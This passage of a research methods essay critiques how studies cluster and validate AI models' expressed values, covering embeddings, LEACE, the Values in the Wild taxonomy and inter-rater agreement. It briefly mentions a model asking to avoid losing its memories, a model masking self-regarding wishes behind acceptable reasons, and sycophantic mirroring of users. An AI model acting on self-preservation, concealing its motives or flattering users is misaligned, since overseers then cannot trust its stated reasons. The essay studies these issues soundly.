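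Entailment works well for grouping factual answers, because two different answers to a factual question usually contradict each other. Cao and colleagues rely on this, and their rule also merges answers that merely don't contradict each other. Applied to the eight invented answers, the rule would probably return two clusters, ABDEFH and CG, which match the grouping by stance. Someone can want memory, fewer abusive chats and more time to check their work at the same time, but wanting no change conflicts with all of these. The strict rule described earlier put every answer in its own cluster.

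Neither version finds the group AFH, whose members all have the aim of serving users better. A more accurate entailment model wouldn't solve this, because two requests can share an aim without either entailing the other.

### Telling the embedding model what to compare

Some newer embedding models accept an instruction along with the text, such as "Find arguments supporting this claim". Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026), in *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, tested whether three of these models follow such instructions. Of the arguments returned by the best model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, 39.7% were on the right topic but took the wrong side. Adding a second model that reads the claim and the argument together, which usually improves search results, reduced this only to 38.5%.

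To find out why, the researchers deleted one word at a time from the query and measured how the similarity changed. Deleting a stance word such as "supporting" should noticeably raise the query's similarity to a wrong-side argument. In the original Qwen model, it changed the similarity by only 0.036 on average. Fine-tuning on pairs of arguments from opposite sides raised the average change to 0.238 and cut the wrong-side results to 2%.

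The fine-tuned model, however, more often returned results with the right stance but the wrong topic. On arguments written by GPT-5, the share of such results rose from 5.6% to 12.9%. Sparacino and colleagues call this "topical collapse" and attribute it to the model relying too heavily on words like "supports" and "refutes". More varied training data reduced the problem in the stronger models. A researcher grouping answers by intent might not mind losing the topic, but the reliance on keywords would be a problem. A model tuned in this way to compare aims might group "Remember past chats, to help people better" with "More memory would not help people", because both contain "help people".

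Instructions can work better when combined with labelled examples. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) built classifiers from several embedding models, including the same Qwen model, with an instruction to classify stance. For each topic, the researchers averaged the embeddings of texts that people had labelled "in favor", did the same for "against", and checked which average a new text was closer to. One of the models reached 90% accuracy. Both averages concern the same topic, so the topic largely cancels out and stance has more influence. But this method needs labelled examples of every category, so it can't reveal unexpected ones.

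Researchers also need human examples to check whether an embedding model suits their question. *Grounding Text Embeddings in Stakeholder Associations* (2026) proposes that experts arrange texts on a flat map by their own sense of similarity, and that researchers then compare the map with the embeddings. An expert judging by intent would place A near F, and a researcher could see whether the model does too.

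### Extracting the purpose before embedding

Embedding extracted labels instead of full answers can reduce the influence of wording, and the extraction prompt can ask specifically for purposes. A's label might then be "to serve users better" and B's "to avoid losing its memories", which should move A away from B and closer to F and H.

Few studies test this directly on purposes, but related tasks give some support. *ArguAgent* replaced embeddings with claims extracted by a language model, and reports that this distinguished opposite positions more reliably. It calls the check preliminary, with one person classifying 200 student responses. In the metaphor study, the label model received some identical answers in separate batches. Among the new answers, the labels matched for 116 of 118 such pairs. Every disagreement was about the point the metaphor made, not what it compared time to. These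 answers were short and easy, but the pattern suggests that label models are more consistent about what a text mentions than about the point it makes.

Extraction adds the label model's own errors. If the prompt requires one purpose for F, whose reason is unclear, the label model will supply one, and the published category won't show that the reason was unclear. An early error can also affect every later batch if the label model adds to a shared list as it reads, as it did in the metaphor study. Shared wording in the extracted statements can also affect the grouping. If the label model writes "to improve service" for A and "to improve its situation" for D, an embedding may place them close together because both contain "to improve". Asking for a fixed form of words would reduce this, but the prompt would then determine more of the grouping.

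### Removing language, source or style

If researchers know what is distorting the embeddings, they can try to subtract it. Fan and colleagues describe an embedding x as a sum of parts:

$$x=B_z z+B_c c+B_u u+\varepsilon$$

Here z is the content of interest, c is a known distraction such as language, u stands for unknown distractions and ε is noise. The matrices B translate each part into the embedding's numbers. When a researcher multiplies two embeddings to get their similarity, the distractions contribute along with the content. A method called LEACE finds the matrix P that changes the embeddings as little as possible while removing every linear trace of c:

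$$\min_P\;E\|Px-x\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \operatorname{Cov}(Px,c)=0$$

The improvement can be large. With one embedding model, searching with a Swiss court summary in German or Italian returned its counterpart in the other language as the first result 17.5% of the time before the correction and 82.6% after. The correction also raised the purity of clusters of American policy texts from three sources, with all ten embedding models tested. Purity, the share of texts that belong to the most common topic in their cluster, rose from 0.21–0.33 to 0.30–0.48. Even in the best case, more than half the texts were still outside their cluster's main topic.

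LEACE needs every text to be labelled for the distraction, which is easy when the distraction is language or the name of the studied model but hard when it is style. Kiepura and colleagues tried two methods without labels. One removed the direction of greatest variation, and the other used k-means clusters in place of labels. Both improved the search for related texts on average, but some of the unwanted information remained. More flexible tests could sometimes recover it when linear tests nearly failed.

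The correction introduces a new error because it also removes any content that correlates with the distraction. Suppose a researcher eliminates house style by removing information about which model wrote each answer. The condition Cov(Px, c) = 0 then makes the average embedding the same for every model. If one model appeals to honesty far more often than another, the correction will shrink or erase that difference. It may suit a study of which values occur in the whole collection, but not one that compares models. Methods without labels carry a related risk. If the answers differ most in what they value, removing the direction of greatest variation removes those differences.

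### When the text does not settle the intent

Some errors would remain even if a method grouped every answer by its stated purpose. "I would like to remember past chats" could be an attempt to serve users, an expression of regret or an agreeable reply to a question that invites requests. A reader can sometimes tell from the rest of the answer, but short answers often have no rest. If training discourages a model from expressing wishes on its own behalf, it might write A in circumstances where it would otherwise have written B. Both texts would then be about the same request, and only the acceptable reason would reach the cluster. (Whether a value in text that a user asked for belongs to the model at all is a further question.)

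A stated reason may also have little to do with what a model chooses. In *LLM Tropes*, Llama 3 tended to agree with political statements when it had to pick an option and to disagree when it could write freely. Where the two answers differed, the reasons in its free text can't explain the option it picked.

As described earlier, Chetvergov and colleagues and *Brief explorations in LLM value rankings* found only a partial link between stated values and choices. Both studies started from ratings or rankings, not clusters of free-text reasons, so they are only weak evidence of how well such clusters would predict behaviour. If 30% of a model's answers fall under "protective values", a reader can conclude that the model often gives protective reasons when asked that question. To claim that the model acts protectively, a researcher would need to observe its choices in situations where protecting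 someone conflicts with another aim.

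## Do the categories come from the answers or from the researcher?

*Values in the Wild*, by Huang and colleagues, sorts the values that Anthropic's Claude models express in conversations with users into five broad categories. One of these, "protective values", makes up 13.9% of the values recorded. The labels within it, such as "anti-corruption", came from the conversations. But the researchers decided in advance that there would be five broad categories, and a different instruction to the model that wrote the labels would have produced different labels. The paper's appendices describe most of these choices, so readers can see which parts of the result depend on Claude's answers and which depend on the researchers.

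### From 700,000 conversations to five categories

Huang and colleagues started with 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, kept the 308,210 (44%) that it classed as calling for subjective judgement. Its instructions gave "Debug this function" as an example of a mostly objective request, to be removed, and "How should I architect this application?" as an example of a mostly subjective one, to be kept. People who checked 90 of these decisions agreed with 97.8% of them, which suggests that Haiku applied the rule well. The check did not test whether the rule kept the right conversations. For example, the filter removed most conversations in which Claude answered factual questions, so the results include little about its care over accuracy in those answers.

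Claude 3.5 Sonnet then read each remaining conversation and named the values Claude had expressed, in one to four words each. Its instructions were to look for values that Claude promoted through its own choices, considerations the user had not raised, and values that showed in how Claude redirected a request. It also counted user values that Claude endorsed and helped to achieve. This produced 3,307 different labels. For privacy, no person read the conversations, and the system discarded any label that occurred in only one or a few of them, so a looser privacy rule would have given a longer list.

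To group the labels, the researchers embedded them and used k-means to find neighbourhoods of similar ones. A label model proposed broader categories for each neighbourhood, merged duplicates, assigned every label to a category, and renamed each category to fit what it now contained. The procedure then repeated these steps on the categories themselves. The researchers chose the number of levels, L = 4, and the number of categories at the top, 5. The algorithm sets the sizes in between by shrinking each level in the same proportion:

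$$\frac{n_{l}}{n_{l-1}}=\left(\frac{n_{\text{top}}}{n_{\text{base}}}\right)^{1/(L-1)}$$

Here n_l is the number of categories at level l, n_top is 5 and n_base is 3,307. Each level should be about 11.5% as large as the one below it, which gives roughly 380, 44 and 5 categories. The published taxonomy has 266, 26 and 5, probably because the label model merged duplicates. The calculation does not depend on whether the labels fall more naturally into four broad groups or nine. Finally, the researchers reviewed every cluster and rewrote any names and descriptions that were unclear, wordy or inaccurate.

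| Step | Result | What shaped it | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 308,210 conversations | Where "subjective" begins | Researchers wrote the scale, Haiku applied it |
| Extraction | 3,307 labels | What counts as expressing a value | Researchers wrote the prompt, Sonnet applied it |
| Lower categories | 266 and 26 | Embedding model, number of levels, merging | Researchers set the levels, a label model merged |
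| Top categories | 5 | A number fixed in advance | Researchers |
| Names | One per category | Clarity and accuracy | A label model drafted, researchers edited |

Other projects have reduced much the same list of values to very different sizes. *Brief explorations in LLM value rankings* used a language model to merge similar labels in a closely related list, which cut it from 3,302 values to 2,940. For Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, a follow-up from July 2026, researchers merged the 3,307 labels by hand into 339. The projects differ in how similar two labels must be to be merged.

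### What the five shares can mean

| Category | Share of value mentions | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Practical | 31.4% | Doing work well, efficiency, use of resources |
| Epistemic | 22.2% | Gaining, organising and checking knowledge |
| Social | 21.4% | Relationships, community, respect |
| Protective | 13.9% | Safety, security, ethical treatment |
| Personal | 11.1% | Growth, self-expression, wellbeing |

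These percentages are shares of all value mentions, not of conversations. With an average of four mentions per conversation, 13.9% is about 56 protective mentions per 100 conversations. So up to about 56% of conversations could contain a protective value, or fewer if some contain more than one.

The shares also depend on where a few very common labels are placed. "Professionalism" appears in 22.9% of conversations and makes up about 5.7% of all mentions. The taxonomy has "Professional and technical excellence" under practical values and "Professional ethics" under protective ones. If "professionalism" currently counts as practical, as seems likely, moving it to protective would lower the practical share to 25.7% and raise the protective share to 19.6%. Practical values would still come first. But practical and epistemic values together would fall from 53.6% to 47.9% of mentions, so they would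 no longer make up over half, as Huang and colleagues report.

The order of the epistemic and social categories is even less secure, since only 0.8 percentage points separate them. "Accuracy" alone makes up about 1.3% of mentions, so moving one label of that size between the two categories could change which comes second.

Huang and colleagues also report that many labels fit the principles behind Claude's training, which are helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. For example, "elderly welfare" fits harmlessness and "historical accuracy" fits honesty. They take this as a sign that the model generally behaves as intended. But principles this broad would fit most well-meaning labels, so the match would be stronger evidence with a count of the labels that fit none of the three. The taxonomy has some of these, such as "dominance" and "amorality", though they are very rare.

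### The same conversations under different prompts

Huang and colleagues also wrote a second extraction prompt that counts only values the assistant explicitly states. It ignores ordinary politeness and professionalism unless the assistant emphasizes them. They demonstrate both prompts on two public conversations with another chatbot. In one, a user wants shorter product titles for a shopping website. In the other, a user wants proof that Islam forbids currency trading, and the assistant replies that scholars disagree.

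| Conversation | Values with the main prompt | Values with the stated-only prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Product titles | helpfulness, efficiency, clarity, practical competence | none |
| Currency trading | epistemic humility, religious respect, neutrality, deference to expertise | epistemic humility, deference to expertise |

Both readings of the product titles are reasonable. Someone who shortens a title on request is being helpful and clear, but hasn't said anything about what matters to them. Across the whole sample, the two prompts give quite different pictures of Claude. With the main prompt, the most common value is "helpfulness", at 23.4% of conversations. With the stated-only prompt, the prominent values include "intellectual honesty" (2.6%), "harm prevention" (0.9%) and "epistemic humility" (0.8%). A newspaper could describe Claude as eager to please or as high-minded, depending on which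 figures it used.

The researchers considered leaving out the helpfulness that everyone expects of an assistant. They kept it because service values make up a large part of what Claude expresses, so the picture would be incomplete without them. That is a fair reason if the aim is to describe everything Claude does. The prompt that leaves out helpfulness would be better for a reader who wants to know what distinguishes Claude from other polite assistants.

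The choice of prompt also affects the comparison between Claude and its users. Huang and colleagues found that Claude's values are concentrated in a few labels while people's are more diverse, with "authenticity" the most common human value at only 3.8% of conversations. They attribute this to the assistant's consistent role and people's varied priorities. But to protect users' privacy, they recorded only the values people stated explicitly, while for Claude they also counted values it showed without stating. When the prompt counts only Claude's stated values, "intellectual honesty" appears in only 2.6% of conversations, much closer to the human figures. Some of the contrast may therefore come from using different prompts for Claude and its users.

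Even the estimate of how often users express values depends on the prompt. Using a prompt for direct statements of human values, the study found at least one in 45.1% of conversations. Using another prompt, which classified how Claude responded to values the user "expresses or strongly implies", it found some in 64.3%.

Later studies can reuse these definitions. *Where do LLM values come from*, for example, uses Huang and colleagues' definition of a value. Two studies that share this definition could still count different things as values, because it leaves open whether to include routine helpfulness.

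### Question wording and the mix of requests

In studies that ask models set questions, the researcher also shapes the answers through the wording. The eight invented answers respond to "What would you change about how you are used?", which assumes there is something to change. Asking "What, if anything, would you change?" would probably produce more answers like C and G, in which the model asks for nothing. The categories might stay the same while the share of answers in each changed a lot.

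Researchers can address this by asking about the same value in more than one form. Pourdavood (2026), in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, took 55 items from the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs, and put each to Claude both as a survey question and as a request for advice. A difference that appears in both forms is less likely to come from the wording of either. Pourdavood still had to choose the items, and selected ones on which countries differ widely. Items on which most countries agree might make Claude look much less like any particular region.

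Huang and colleagues studied requests that users had already made instead of writing their own questions, so those requests influence the results as a questionnaire would. Claude states its values more often when it resists or tries to redirect a request, so a week with more attempts to get harmful content would make the model look more principled.

Their comparison of models shows how much the mix of requests can matter. Claude 3 Opus strongly resisted the user's values in 9.5% of conversations, compared with 3.0% for the main sample, which was mostly Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 2.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But when the researchers matched two types of task across the models, the difference did not hold for either type.

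| Strong resistance | Main sample | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| All subjective conversations | 3.0% | 2.1% | 9.5% |
| Creative writing | 9.4% | 10.5% | 7.9% |
| Software development | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

People used Opus more for academic and creative writing, where all three models resist more requests than in software work. Huang and colleagues conclude that Opus remains more "values-laden" after matching for task. This conclusion fits some of their other figures, such as Opus's higher rate of strong support in creative writing (58.7%, against 40.2% and 37.2% for the other two models), but not its rate of strong resistance.

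### Whose value is in a requested prayer?

If a user asks for a religious prayer and Claude writes one, the text will express devotion. Huang and colleagues came across this problem when they checked the labels. Devotion fits their definition of a value because it guides what Claude writes, but they doubt that one can say Claude holds it, to the extent that Claude can hold any value. They also point out that Claude refuses content it strongly disagrees with, so writing the prayer implies some acceptance. But a speechwriter accepts a very wide range of opinions in that sense.

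The problem seemed worse to them with marketing copy than with fiction, and marketing copy was common. The three tasks in which users most often expressed "authenticity" were creating marketing content, writing fiction and preparing career materials. When users expressed any value, the most common pairing was authenticity in both the user's messages and Claude's replies. Some of these conversations must be about people who want to live authentically. In others, the user may simply have asked for an advertisement that sounds authentic, and Claude wrote one.

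When users expressed a value, Claude repeated it in about 20% of supportive conversations but in only 1.2% of those with strong resistance. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, it is unclear when such mirroring is appropriate and when it is sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Either way, the value counts as Claude's, because the extraction prompt is written to find places where Claude endorses the user's values.

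A stricter definition could count only values that recur whatever the user asks for. Huang and colleagues looked for these with the *coefficient of variation*, the standard deviation of a value's frequency across tasks divided by its average frequency. A lower coefficient means a steadier value. Claude's steadiest values were "transparency" (1.23), "helpfulness" (1.30) and "thoroughness" (1.42). The researchers suggest that such values may guide Claude as psychologists think values guide people. But a coefficient above 1 means the frequency typically varies between tasks by more than its average, so even the steadiest values depended heavily on what the user wanted.

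### What the human check tested

Six people reviewed the label model's output for 80 conversations. The main sample was private, so these conversations came from users who had submitted them as feedback and allowed research on them, and they may not be typical. The reviewers saw the labels and the label model's short explanation. Huang and colleagues told them to think of the values they would have chosen, then judge whether the output covered these well and inferred neither too much nor too little. The reviewers accepted 79 of the 80 outputs (98.8%).

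This is good evidence that the labels were rarely absurd, but weaker evidence that they were the right ones, because accepting a reasonable list is easier than producing the same list independently. A reviewer who accepted "helpfulness, efficiency, clarity, practical competence" for the product titles would probably have accepted "conciseness, attention to detail" too. The stated-only prompt also scored 98.8%, although it returns "none" for the same conversation. So reviewers can approve nearly everything from two prompts that lead to different conclusions about Claude.

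The researchers did not test whether reviewers would agree with one another, which they name as a limitation. Reviewers accepted two other outputs less often, approving 93.8% of the labels for users' values and 90.0% of the classifications of how Claude responded. For the classifications, they found it hard to tell mild support from strong support.

The check also covered only extraction, so it did not test whether "patient autonomy" belongs under personal values, where the taxonomy groups it with "team autonomy" and "learner autonomy". A doctor might well expect it under protective values, next to the rights and dignity of vulnerable people.

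The model that assigned the labels and the models being studied were all Claude models. Huang and colleagues say that Claude may be inclined to see helpfulness because its training stresses it, but may also understand the principles at work better than an outside model would. Their prompts didn't mention that the assistant was Claude, though this was often recognisable.

A shared vocabulary is another possible problem. If Anthropic's training made Claude favor terms such as "epistemic humility" and "harm prevention", a Claude label model will tend to describe any careful answer in those terms. The resulting list will then fit Anthropic's principles partly because the label model was trained on them. A label model from another company might describe the same answers as "evasive" or "non-committal", but it would have its own biases.

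### Four axes instead of five categories

In the 2026 follow-up, Anthropic kept the vocabulary but dropped the five categories. The researchers sampled 309,815 subjective conversations, about 5,000 for each of three newer models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) in each of 20 languages. A labelling model marked each of the 339 merged values as present or absent in every conversation. The researchers then looked for values that tend to occur together and summarised the patterns as four axes, each running between two groups of values.

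| Axis | Values at one end | Values at the other end |
|---|---|---|
| Deference vs. caution | accommodation, respect for preferences | responsible guidance, harm reduction |
| Warmth vs. rigour | positive framing, encouragement | accuracy, transparency |
| Depth vs. brevity | nuance, critical thinking | brevity, compliance |
| Candour vs. execution | honesty, intellectual humility | results orientation, optimisation |

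In the usual version of this technique, each conversation gets a score on each axis:

$$s_i=\sum_{j}w_j\,v_{ij}$$

Here v_ij records whether value j is present in conversation i, and w_j is the weight of that value on the axis. Suppose "warmth" and "encouragement" each have a weight of 1, and "accuracy" and "rigour" each have a weight of −1. A conversation with warmth and encouragement scores 2, and one with accuracy and rigour scores −2. A conversation with warmth and accuracy scores 0, as does one with none of the four values.

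Axes avoid some of the problems of categories. They allow for degrees, so researchers don't need a cutoff for what counts as a warm answer. A value can also count towards more than one axis. "Transparency" contributes to both rigour and candour, whereas the earlier taxonomy had to put it in one place. The taxonomy groups labels with similar embeddings, while the axes group labels that occur in the same conversations, so the axes can connect values that don't sound alike.

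The axes lose information too. A model that is often both warm and accurate gets the same average score as one that is seldom either, although users would easily tell them apart. The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*, a news report with further details of the method, adds that two of the axes don't join true opposites. Depth and brevity could appear in the same conversation, and so could candour and execution. An axis also can't show the share of conversations in which a value appears, which readers often want to know.

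The researcher also partly chooses the number and direction of the axes. Rotating a set of axes does not change how much variation they capture together, but it can change the personalities they suggest. For example, turning the warmth and candour axes by 45 degrees would give one axis from "warm and candid" to "rigorous and polished" and another from "warm and polished" to "rigorous and candid".

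### What 15% and a quarter of a standard deviation amount to

The four axes capture 15% of the variation in Claude's values. According to The Decoder, that is 15% of what remained after the researchers adjusted for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed. The adjustment partly addresses the problem of the prayer, because it removes variation that could be predicted from the request.

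If the 339 values varied equally and independently, four axes would capture about 1.2%. Fifteen per cent is more than that, so some values tend to occur together. But 85% of the remaining variation lies outside the four axes, so two conversations with identical scores could still express very different values.

The models' averages differ only slightly compared with the variation across conversations, as Anthropic notes. Anthropic reports each average in standard deviations from the mean of all conversations. Opus 4.7 is furthest from that mean, at 0.24 towards caution, while Sonnet 4.6 is 0.14 in the opposite direction, towards deference. If the scores follow a bell curve with the same spread for both models, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 conversation about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the models did not differ. With roughly 100,000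 conversations per model, a gap of that size is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Anthropic argues that the method must be measuring something real because its results match people's impressions. Users have commented that Opus 4.7 hedges more than other models, staff described Opus 4.6 as brief, and Anthropic's launch post called Sonnet 4.6 warm. The match is some evidence for the method, since one that produced noise would be unlikely to find the hedging that users had noticed. The Decoder objects that the results mostly match Anthropic's own descriptions of its models, so the agreement isn't an independent check.

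Some of the matches are also weaker than they look. Staff associated brevity with Opus 4.6, but the published averages put Sonnet 4.6 further towards brevity (0.14) than Opus 4.6 (0.08). The staff may have been comparing Opus 4.6 only with Opus 4.7.

Rigour presents a similar difficulty. The three models contributed about the same number of conversations, so their averages on an axis should roughly cancel out. Sonnet 4.6 is at 0.17 towards warmth and Opus 4.6 at 0.10 towards rigour, which leaves Opus 4.7 at about 0.07 towards rigour, slightly less than Opus 4.6. But Anthropic writes that Opus 4.7 leans most towards rigour and is known for it. Unless the samples were less equal than described, this impression doesn't match the measurement.

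Even perfect agreement between users and a label model would show that the axes reflect differences readers can see, but those could be differences in manner, such as hedging or brevity, as much as in values. It would not show that four is the right number of axes.

Some of the differences between languages may come from the label model. Claude scored highest for warmth in Hindi and Arabic, and for rigour in English and Russian. According to The Decoder, the label model was Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models under study. It might, for example, label ordinary politeness in Hindi as warmth. Anthropic tested for this with 800 conversations translated into eight languages, but did not rule out remaining bias. Ideally, the labels would match across languages because the content is the same. The labels are also short English phrases, which Huang and colleagues had already said might represent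 other cultures poorly.

The 339 values were discovered in February 2025 conversations with earlier models. The follow-up uses them as a fixed codebook. The label model marks whether each value appears in conversations from May 2026, so it can't record a value that only the newer models express.

### Lists made for people and lists made from models' words

Many researchers start from a framework that psychologists made for people. The most common is Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, which has 10 to 19 values, depending on the version, including power, benevolence and stimulation. Milton Rokeach's older list has 36. Because such lists exist before the study begins, a researcher can't adjust them to suit the results.

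Fixed items also let researchers compare models with people. Pourdavood compared Claude's answers with survey data from 90 countries and found that they most resembled answers from Northern European and English-speaking countries. Researchers can't do the same with the 3,307 labels drawn from Claude's own conversations, because no survey has asked people across those countries about values such as "architectural clarity".

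Huang and colleagues object that we are unlikely to learn much about a model from its score for a value such as hedonism. Schwartz's theory lists values and describes how they relate to each other. People who rate power highly tend to rate benevolence lower, for example, and this pattern helps give the scores their meaning. If a model's ratings don't show the same pattern, a high score for power may not mean what it would mean for a person. Human frameworks also leave out much of what an assistant does. Huang and colleagues found few that include values such as "logical coherence" or "strategic thinking", which are common in Claude's work.

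The alternative is to build the vocabulary from models' own words. Psychologists studying personality did something similar when they collected the adjectives people use to describe each other, assuming that a language will have words for the differences that matter to its speakers. Biedma and colleagues applied this idea to language models in ValueLex, a framework they proposed in 2024. They collected value words from more than 30 models and reduced them to three main dimensions: competence, character and integrity.

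Such a vocabulary can include values that no human framework lists. But the assumption behind it is less secure for models, because they learned their words from people. A model asked for value words may produce "integrity" because companies and charities describe themselves that way. The researcher also chooses the models, the prompt and the method for reducing the vocabulary. ValueLex has three dimensions, *Values in the Wild* has five categories, and the follow-up has four axes, although all three started from words that models wrote or chose.

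The two kinds of list overlap more than this contrast suggests. Huang and colleagues report that every value on Schwartz's and Rokeach's lists seems to have an equivalent in their taxonomy. Schwartz's "stimulation", for instance, corresponds to both "Intellectual curiosity and exploration" and "Playfulness and humor". This could be because the human frameworks describe values that Claude's answers express, or because one can find a counterpart for almost anything among thousands of labels.

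### Interpretation as a defence

Many qualitative researchers would not be troubled by the researcher's influence on the categories. Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke, the psychologists who developed a widely used approach called reflexive thematic analysis, argue that researchers create themes by reading the material with particular questions, knowledge and assumptions, rather than finding themes already in the data. They ask researchers to think about this influence and be open about it, not to try to remove it. They also don't think high agreement between two coders proves a theme correct, since the coders may simply have had the same training.

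This is a good defence when the researcher offers one reading among several and gives readers enough to question it. Someone who grouped the eight invented answers by intent could say so, explain why intent mattered to the study and print all eight answers. A reader who cared more about topic could then regroup them in a few minutes, and neither would need to claim that five was the true number of groups.

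It works less well when a study presents its categories as measurements. A claim that one model expresses protective values more often than another assumes that the label model applied its labels in the same way to both sets of answers. Disclosing the prompt doesn't show that it did. Braun and Clarke's approach also relies on an interpreter who can reflect on how their background affects what they see. A label model can generate an explanation for each label, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did in Huang and colleagues' study, but the explanation is also model output and may not describe what led to the label.

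Huang and colleagues disclosed a great deal by these standards. They published their prompts, stated that they had chosen five top categories, acknowledged that the extraction involves significant interpretation, and released the taxonomy with the frequency of each value. Readers who dislike the five categories can regroup the same labels. The labels are harder to dispute because the conversations are private. For example, a reader who thinks the values in a prayer written by the model belong to the user who requested it can remove "religious values" from the list, but can't find out how often "authenticity" came from advertising copy.

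## How can a set of categories be validated?

To validate a set of categories, a researcher checks whether it can support the claims people make with it. Huang and colleagues show how they built their five categories, but that doesn't validate them. The claim that 13.9% of a model's values are protective requires at least that other readers would call the same answers protective. Claiming that the model holds protective values requires much more, including evidence that the category helps predict what the model does in new situations. Researchers usually start by checking whether readers agree.

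### Blind coding by independent readers

In *blind coding*, two or more people receive the codebook and a random sample of answers. They sort the answers without seeing each other's labels or those of the label model. The researcher then measures how often they agree, allowing for luck. *Cohen's kappa* does this for two readers:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here p_o is the share of answers on which the readers agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance if each assigned answers at random but used every category as often as before. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

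Suppose two readers decide which of 100 answers are "protective". Each uses the category 90 times, and they agree on 90 answers.

| | Second reader: protective | Second reader: other |
|---|---|---|
| First reader: protective | 85 | 5 |
| First reader: other | 5 | 5 |

Chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44. If each reader had split the answers evenly between the two categories, 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80. The low figure reflects a real problem with the rarer category. The first reader put ten answers under "other", and the second reader agreed about only five of them.

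Some statisticians think kappa is too harsh when one category dominates. Gwet's AC1 assumes that readers guess on only some of the answers, and it puts chance agreement in this example at 0.18 instead of 0.82. AC1 is therefore 0.88, twice the kappa for the same table. *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026), which compares hand-made and machine-made taxonomies in software engineering, uses a version of Gwet's measure for graded ratings because it works better when categories are used unevenly. A researcher who publishes only one of these figures could make the same readers look careless or excellent, so it helps to publish the whole table.

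*Krippendorff's alpha* compares disagreements instead of agreements:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. In the example they are 0.10 and 0.181, which gives an alpha of 0.45. Alpha works with any number of readers, allows for missing labels and can treat near misses as smaller errors. Krippendorff usually advises relying on results with an alpha of at least 0.8, and drawing only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.8.

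How well people agree depends a lot on the text. *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) used 5,072 answers in which members of a German survey panel explained why they took part. Two survey researchers independently sorted the answers into 22 categories, such as "incentive" and "curiosity", and reached a kappa of 0.91. The form had a separate line for each reason, so most answers contained only one reason.

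*Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?* (Kostina, Dikaiakos and colleagues, 2026) describes a much harder task. Six experts read 12 interviews of about two hours each with people in China, and judged which of Schwartz's values mattered most to each person. Even after the researchers mapped these choices to Schwartz's ten broad values, the experts' agreement (alpha) was only 0.389. Models' answers to open questions are usually much shorter than these interviews, but the reader often has to infer the value in the same way.

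High agreement can also mislead, because readers may share a mistake. If they follow a codebook that puts every request for memory under "self-interest", they can agree perfectly and still misplace the invented answer A, a request for memory in order to help people.

A label model's agreement with itself across repeated runs is even weaker evidence. When von der Heyde and colleagues ran GPT-4o twice on the German answers, the two sets of labels had a correlation-type score of 0.99, but the model's macro F1 against the human labels was only about 0.7. (F1 combines the share of answers assigned to a category that belong there with the share of the category's true members that the model found. Macro F1 averages this over categories, so rare ones count as much as common ones.) Mistral NeMo gave the same labels both times but did worse than GPT-4o against the human labels.

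The models' scores also varied widely by category, from around 0.9 on "incentive", "interest" and "fun" to between 0.02 and 0.3 on "no reason", "other" and a catch-all for other features of the survey. GPT-4o returned no usable category for more than 60% of the answers that people had coded as "no reason", which included "don't know" and "???". A study of values might have similar trouble with evasive or empty answers, which would distort the share of answers that contain no request. After the researchers trained GPT-4o on 4,048 of the human-coded answers, its macro F1 on the rest rose to 0.87.

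### Why approval is easier than agreement

In many studies, reviewers see a label and say whether it is acceptable. This takes less time than blind coding but is an easier test to pass.

Suppose 60 of 100 answers have one reasonable label and the other 40, like the invented answer F, have two equally good ones. A model that always picks a reasonable label will get 100% approval, but two blind readers who choose at random between equally good labels will agree on only about 80 answers. The 98.8% approval in *Values in the Wild* therefore doesn't show how often independent readers would have produced the same labels.

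Researchers can make reviewers' approval of labels more informative by mixing in decoys, which are labels taken from other answers. If reviewers approve 98% of the real labels and 10% of the decoys, they are checking the labels against the text. If they approve 60% of the decoys, the labels are so broad or easy to agree with that approval is little evidence that a label fits its answer.

### Known-answer tests

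Agreement between readers shows that people can use a set of categories consistently, but not that the procedure would find a category that wasn't specified in advance. To test this, a researcher can create texts whose categories are known, run the whole procedure with the labels hidden, and count how many texts end up in the correct category.

Tamkin and colleagues used a test like this in *Clio* (2024), which describes Anthropic's system for summarising how people use AI while protecting their privacy. The system extracts features of each conversation, such as its topic, and sorts them into levels with embeddings, k-means and a label model, much as Huang and colleagues later did with values. The researchers generated 19,476 artificial chats in several languages with a known mix of topics, and the system recovered the right categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing.

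That is good evidence that extraction, embedding, clustering and naming can work together without losing the topic. But a chat that a model writes to fit a topic will probably be a typical example of it. Real conversations change subject, mix several purposes and leave things unsaid, so the accuracy on real chats could be much lower. If one family of models both writes and sorts the artificial texts, its stock phrases may also make them easier to sort.

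An overall score can hide the complete loss of a category. With 20 equally common categories, a procedure that handled 19 perfectly and never found the twentieth would still score 95%. Results for each category matter most when the values of interest are rare.

Recovering topics doesn't show that a method can recover values. A researcher could test this by planting answers in which each of several topics appears with each of several intents. Invented answers A and B are a small example, since both are requests for memory but only A is for the user's sake. If the clusters match the planted topics and mix the intents, the method sorts by topic, whatever names the label model gives the clusters. Hiding the planted answers among real ones would make the test harder, as would planting a category that makes up only 1% of the total.

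A researcher can also split one model's answers into two random halves and run the full comparison as if they came from different models. Any difference between the halves comes from chance or from the procedure, so its size shows how large a difference between real models must be before it deserves attention.

### Intrusion tests

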